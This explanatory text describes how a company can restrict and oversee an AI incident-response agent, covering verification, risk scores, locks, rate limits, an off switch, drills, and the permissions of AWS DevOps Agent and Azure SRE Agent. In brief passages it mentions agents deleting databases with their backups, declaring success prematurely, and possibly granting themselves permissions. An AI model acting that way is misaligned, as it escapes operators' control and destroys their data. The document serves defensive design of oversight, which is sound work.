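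Neither the agent nor the control program should have a login that can reach the backups. Otherwise one command could delete both the database and its backups, as happened at PocketOS. The ticket company could keep nightly copies in a separate account where no one can delete a copy for 30 days. A nightly copy can miss up to a day of orders, so the same account should store a record of every change made since the last copy. The engineers can then restore the database to its state just before a deletion.

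### Checks before a change

Before a change to routers or firewalls takes effect, verification software can work out where traffic would go and reject the change if it breaks a rule. Bilal and colleagues give four common rules: one point must be able to reach another, one point must never reach another, traffic must pass through a certain device such as a firewall, and traffic must not loop endlessly. In a failover, customers must be able to reach the standby's web servers, but its database should be unreachable from outside the company.

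These rules must hold throughout the change. If the agent opens the standby to customers a minute before it puts the firewall in their path, the final configuration is correct, but for that minute attackers can reach the servers directly. For this reason, *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checked safety after every step when it tested agents in emulated networks. Some agents reached a correct answer while breaking the network's constraints, though the models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, are now old.

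Verification checks only what its designers included in the model of the network. It would have passed GitHub's cross-country failover, because the applications could still reach their databases, although too slowly. The checking software can also be faulty, as was the audit tool that should have blocked Facebook's command.

Bilal and colleagues suggest combining verification with a risk score:

Risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

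Novelty is how far the change departs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is the share of the affected configuration that the tests exercise. Suppose the ticket company adds blast radius, novelty and the untested share with equal weights, scores each from 0 to 1, and lets the agent act alone when the total is below 0.5. Restarting one of eight servers with a well-tested script scores 0.125 + 0 + 0 = 0.125. A rehearsed failover might score 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and an untested edit to a router that carries half the traffic might score 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1. The edit has a smaller blast radius than the failover but a higher risk, because nobody has tried it. These weights are invented, and a real operator would have to adjust its own against past incidents. A low score doesn't make a change acceptable if it fails verification.

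Only one recovery should run at a time, because two can undo each other's work, as AWS's two Enactors did. The control program can enforce this with a lock, accepting requests from one recovery while everyone else must wait or deliberately take over. Like the primary database's lease, the lock has to expire so that a crashed agent cannot block the engineer, and each holder needs a number so that the agent cannot later resume an outdated recovery. The program should also repeat the agent's most important check just before making the change.

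A rule on minimum remaining capacity stops an agent from shutting down too much of a service. The ticket company needs all eight of its application servers at midday, so the control program could refuse to take a working server out of service if fewer than seven would remain. Suppose server 3 fails, but the agent confuses two names and asks to restart server 4. That would leave six working servers, so the program refuses. It would allow a restart of server 3, which isn't working anyway. The program doesn't need to know the diagnosis to catch this mistake. The rule doesn't help in a gray failure, because the faulty server still counts as working.

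Rate limits reduce the damage from a repeated mistake. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions their system can take in each cycle and make it wait before responding again to the same kind of alert on the same target. At the ticket company, an agent that needlessly restarted a server every two minutes would lose about 375 orders an hour. A limit of two restarts an hour would reduce that loss to 25 orders an hour.

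The same limit hinders an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 19% in two attempts and 88% in twenty. However, an attacker could use up the allowance just before causing a real fault, so the limit should not apply to the engineer's own login.

### Once a change has begun

In a staged rollout, the control program applies a change to a small part of the service, waits, and then extends it. The less often a harmful change causes failures, the longer the wait must be. Suppose the agent alters a setting on one server that handles 25 orders a minute, and that orders normally never fail. If the new setting makes one order in ten fail, the chance of at least one failure in the first minute is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. If it makes one in a hundred fail, that chance is 22%, and it takes ten minutes to reach 92%. The company can't promote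 a database in stages, because that would cause split brain.

Automatic rollback reverses a change when errors exceed a preset limit. Unlike STRATUS's undo and retry, it doesn't depend on an agent that may already have declared success. Bilal and colleagues propose testing rollback on both harmful and harmless changes. In their invented example, it reverses 18 of 20 harmful changes (90%) and 2 of 20 harmless ones (10%). Reporting only that it reversed half of all 40 changes would hide both rates.

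At the ticket company, the control program has to disable automatic rollback as soon as the standby accepts a customer's order. From then on, a person has to decide whether and how to roll back.

An off switch revokes the agent's permission to request changes. The control program enforces this, because the model could misinterpret a message telling it to stop. Engineers must be able to reach the switch when the main network is down, and a separate emergency network may not be enough, since Facebook's failed along with its main one. If a failover is already under way when the switch is used, it finishes, pauses or reverses according to the company's plan for that step.

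The company also needs a fallback that works without the model. Bilal and colleagues recommend fixed limits on an agent's time and tool calls, and rules that stop it when evidence is missing or contradictory. The ticket company could give the agent three minutes to reach a conclusion. If it takes longer, or its heartbeats stop for 30 seconds, a fixed rule releases its lock and calls the engineer, who can run the same runbooks herself. The majority vote, the leases and the failover script all have to work without the agent, so the company should regularly rehearse recovery with the agent switched off.

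### Permissions for the ticket company's agent

These are reasonable permissions for an agent that has already done well in tests.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Always, through a read-only login | Reading changes nothing, but software should first remove passwords and visitors' text |
| Restart one application server | Without approval, at most twice an hour and subject to the seven-server rule | A needless restart costs about $25, and waiting ten minutes for approval costs $500 |
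| Shift 5% of traffic to the standby | Without approval, for ten minutes, timetable readers only | It helps locate the fault, and people who only read create no conflicting orders |
| Full failover without data loss | The engineer approves. If she doesn't answer in time, two independent signals and the majority vote must agree | A needless failover can disrupt business for a day |
| Promote the standby's database with data loss | The same, but only for a loss of less than six minutes of orders. A manager must approve a larger loss | Nobody can bring the lost orders back |
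| Delete data | Never | It can't be undone, and no recovery needs it urgently |

A full failover avoids data loss only if the primary's database still works and the last copy can finish, for example when the data centre is about to lose power. The storage failure doesn't meet that condition, so the stricter rules for promoting the database apply.

Under the normal copying schedule, at most six minutes of orders can be lost in a disaster. If the standby is further behind than that, the copying had already broken before the disaster, and a person should look for a better copy before anyone opens the standby to customers.

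The company can write a runbook that frees space on a full disk by moving old logs to another disk, instead of the usual remedy of deleting old files.

### How an agent can earn authority

A new agent should start with read-only access. The company can then test the agent in three ways, each closer to real operation, before granting it further permissions.

Replay gives the agent the recorded telemetry of past incidents and compares its diagnosis with the cause that engineers later established. This is safe and needs few resources, but a recording can't show how the network would have responded to the agent's actions. The agent may also find the answer in an old incident report. Bilal and colleagues warn that incidents often repeat one another almost exactly, so the company should test the agent on incidents more recent than any it used to set the agent up.

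In shadow operation, the agent receives live telemetry and records what it would do, but it has no write tools. Engineers handle each incident as usual, then compare their actions with the agent's record. This tests the agent on false alarms from live systems, and the ticket company has about 53 of these a year. It can't show whether the agent's plan would have worked.

Engineers can test an agent with drills, in which they cause a fault on purpose and let the agent carry out the recovery, first in a copy of the service and later in the live service when traffic is low. The drills should include false alarms, missing telemetry, planted log entries and a lost connection to the model, because an agent that has handled only straightforward faults hasn't shown that it can handle these.

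A clean record in a few drills proves little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 124 | 2.4% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that fails about one time in seven could therefore still complete twenty drills without an error. Showing a failure rate under 1% would take 299 drills without an error, or almost 25 years at one drill a month, and a single failure would raise the number to 473. An emulated copy of the service allows ten drills a day, but repeating one fault 299 times would test the agent only on that fault.

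How much evidence the company needs depends on the action. A restart is worth trying if it helps more than 5% of the time, so a handful of drills is enough. A failover requires more evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, a trigger signal that appears in 95% of real disasters may appear in at most 2.4% of false alarms. To show that it meets this limit, an agent that provides the signal would have to dismiss 124 false alarms in a row, which would take more than two years of shadow operation. If the company would accept one wrong deletion in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean drills, which is another reason to forbid deletion.

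The count starts again when the company changes the model, because the old record is from a different agent. With two new models a year, no version would handle 124 live false alarms before it was replaced. The company should therefore save the telemetry from every alarm and replay all of it for each new model. It should also withdraw authority when the record gets worse, for instance by requiring approval again after one needless failover.

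### AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent

Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate incidents in their clouds, and their default permissions differ.

When a customer enables AWS DevOps Agent from AWS's support site, AWS sets up a role (a set of permissions) that lets the agent investigate but not change anything. AWS's earlier advice was to grant the agent only read-only permissions, and when AWS added services to its standard permissions shortly before July 2026, access to them was still read-only, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026).

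Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that an update dated 25 August has since given the agent write permissions, which customers use by configuring an action role. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) provides a set of permissions for what AWS calls "operator-approved mutations". When the agent requests approval for such an action, it pauses until someone approves or rejects the action, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*. AWS also keeps an unalterable record of the agent's activity.

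According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent can run any operation that Azure's command-line tool offers, limited only by the permissions of the agent's own identity. Microsoft's examples include assigning a role, which grants permissions. If the agent's identity allowed that, the agent could give itself more permissions.

According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the customer chooses between two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. The customer also chooses a run mode. In Review mode, an administrator must approve every change, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes changes without asking. Review is the default, according to *Run Modes*, a demonstration site that summarises Microsoft's documentation.

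| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial permissions | Read-only | Reader or Privileged, as the customer chooses |
| How it gets permission to make changes | The customer adds an action role | It uses its own permissions or borrows an administrator's |
| Approval | The agent pauses for approval of elevated actions | Required in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode |

An agent limited to Reader may still be able to do more than read. According to Microsoft, when the agent's identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions temporarily. Only someone with the agent's administrator role can approve this, but if that person has wide permissions, the agent is then in much the same position as Kiro. The ticket company should make sure that nobody who can lend the agent permissions has the right to delete the database.

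Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in live systems and Autonomous mode for those in test systems. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where people consistently approve them. For an alert that occurs fifty times a day, that period could provide plenty of evidence. The ticket company's alarm for a lost site goes off about four times in four weeks, and four correct proposals would still be consistent with a failure rate of 53%. Approval is also weak evidence that a proposal was right. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests.

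With either product, the company would still have to build some of the gates itself. A role can allow an agent to restart servers, but it doesn't check how many would stay running or whether another recovery is under way. The company could put these checks into its runbooks and give the agent permission to run only those runbooks.
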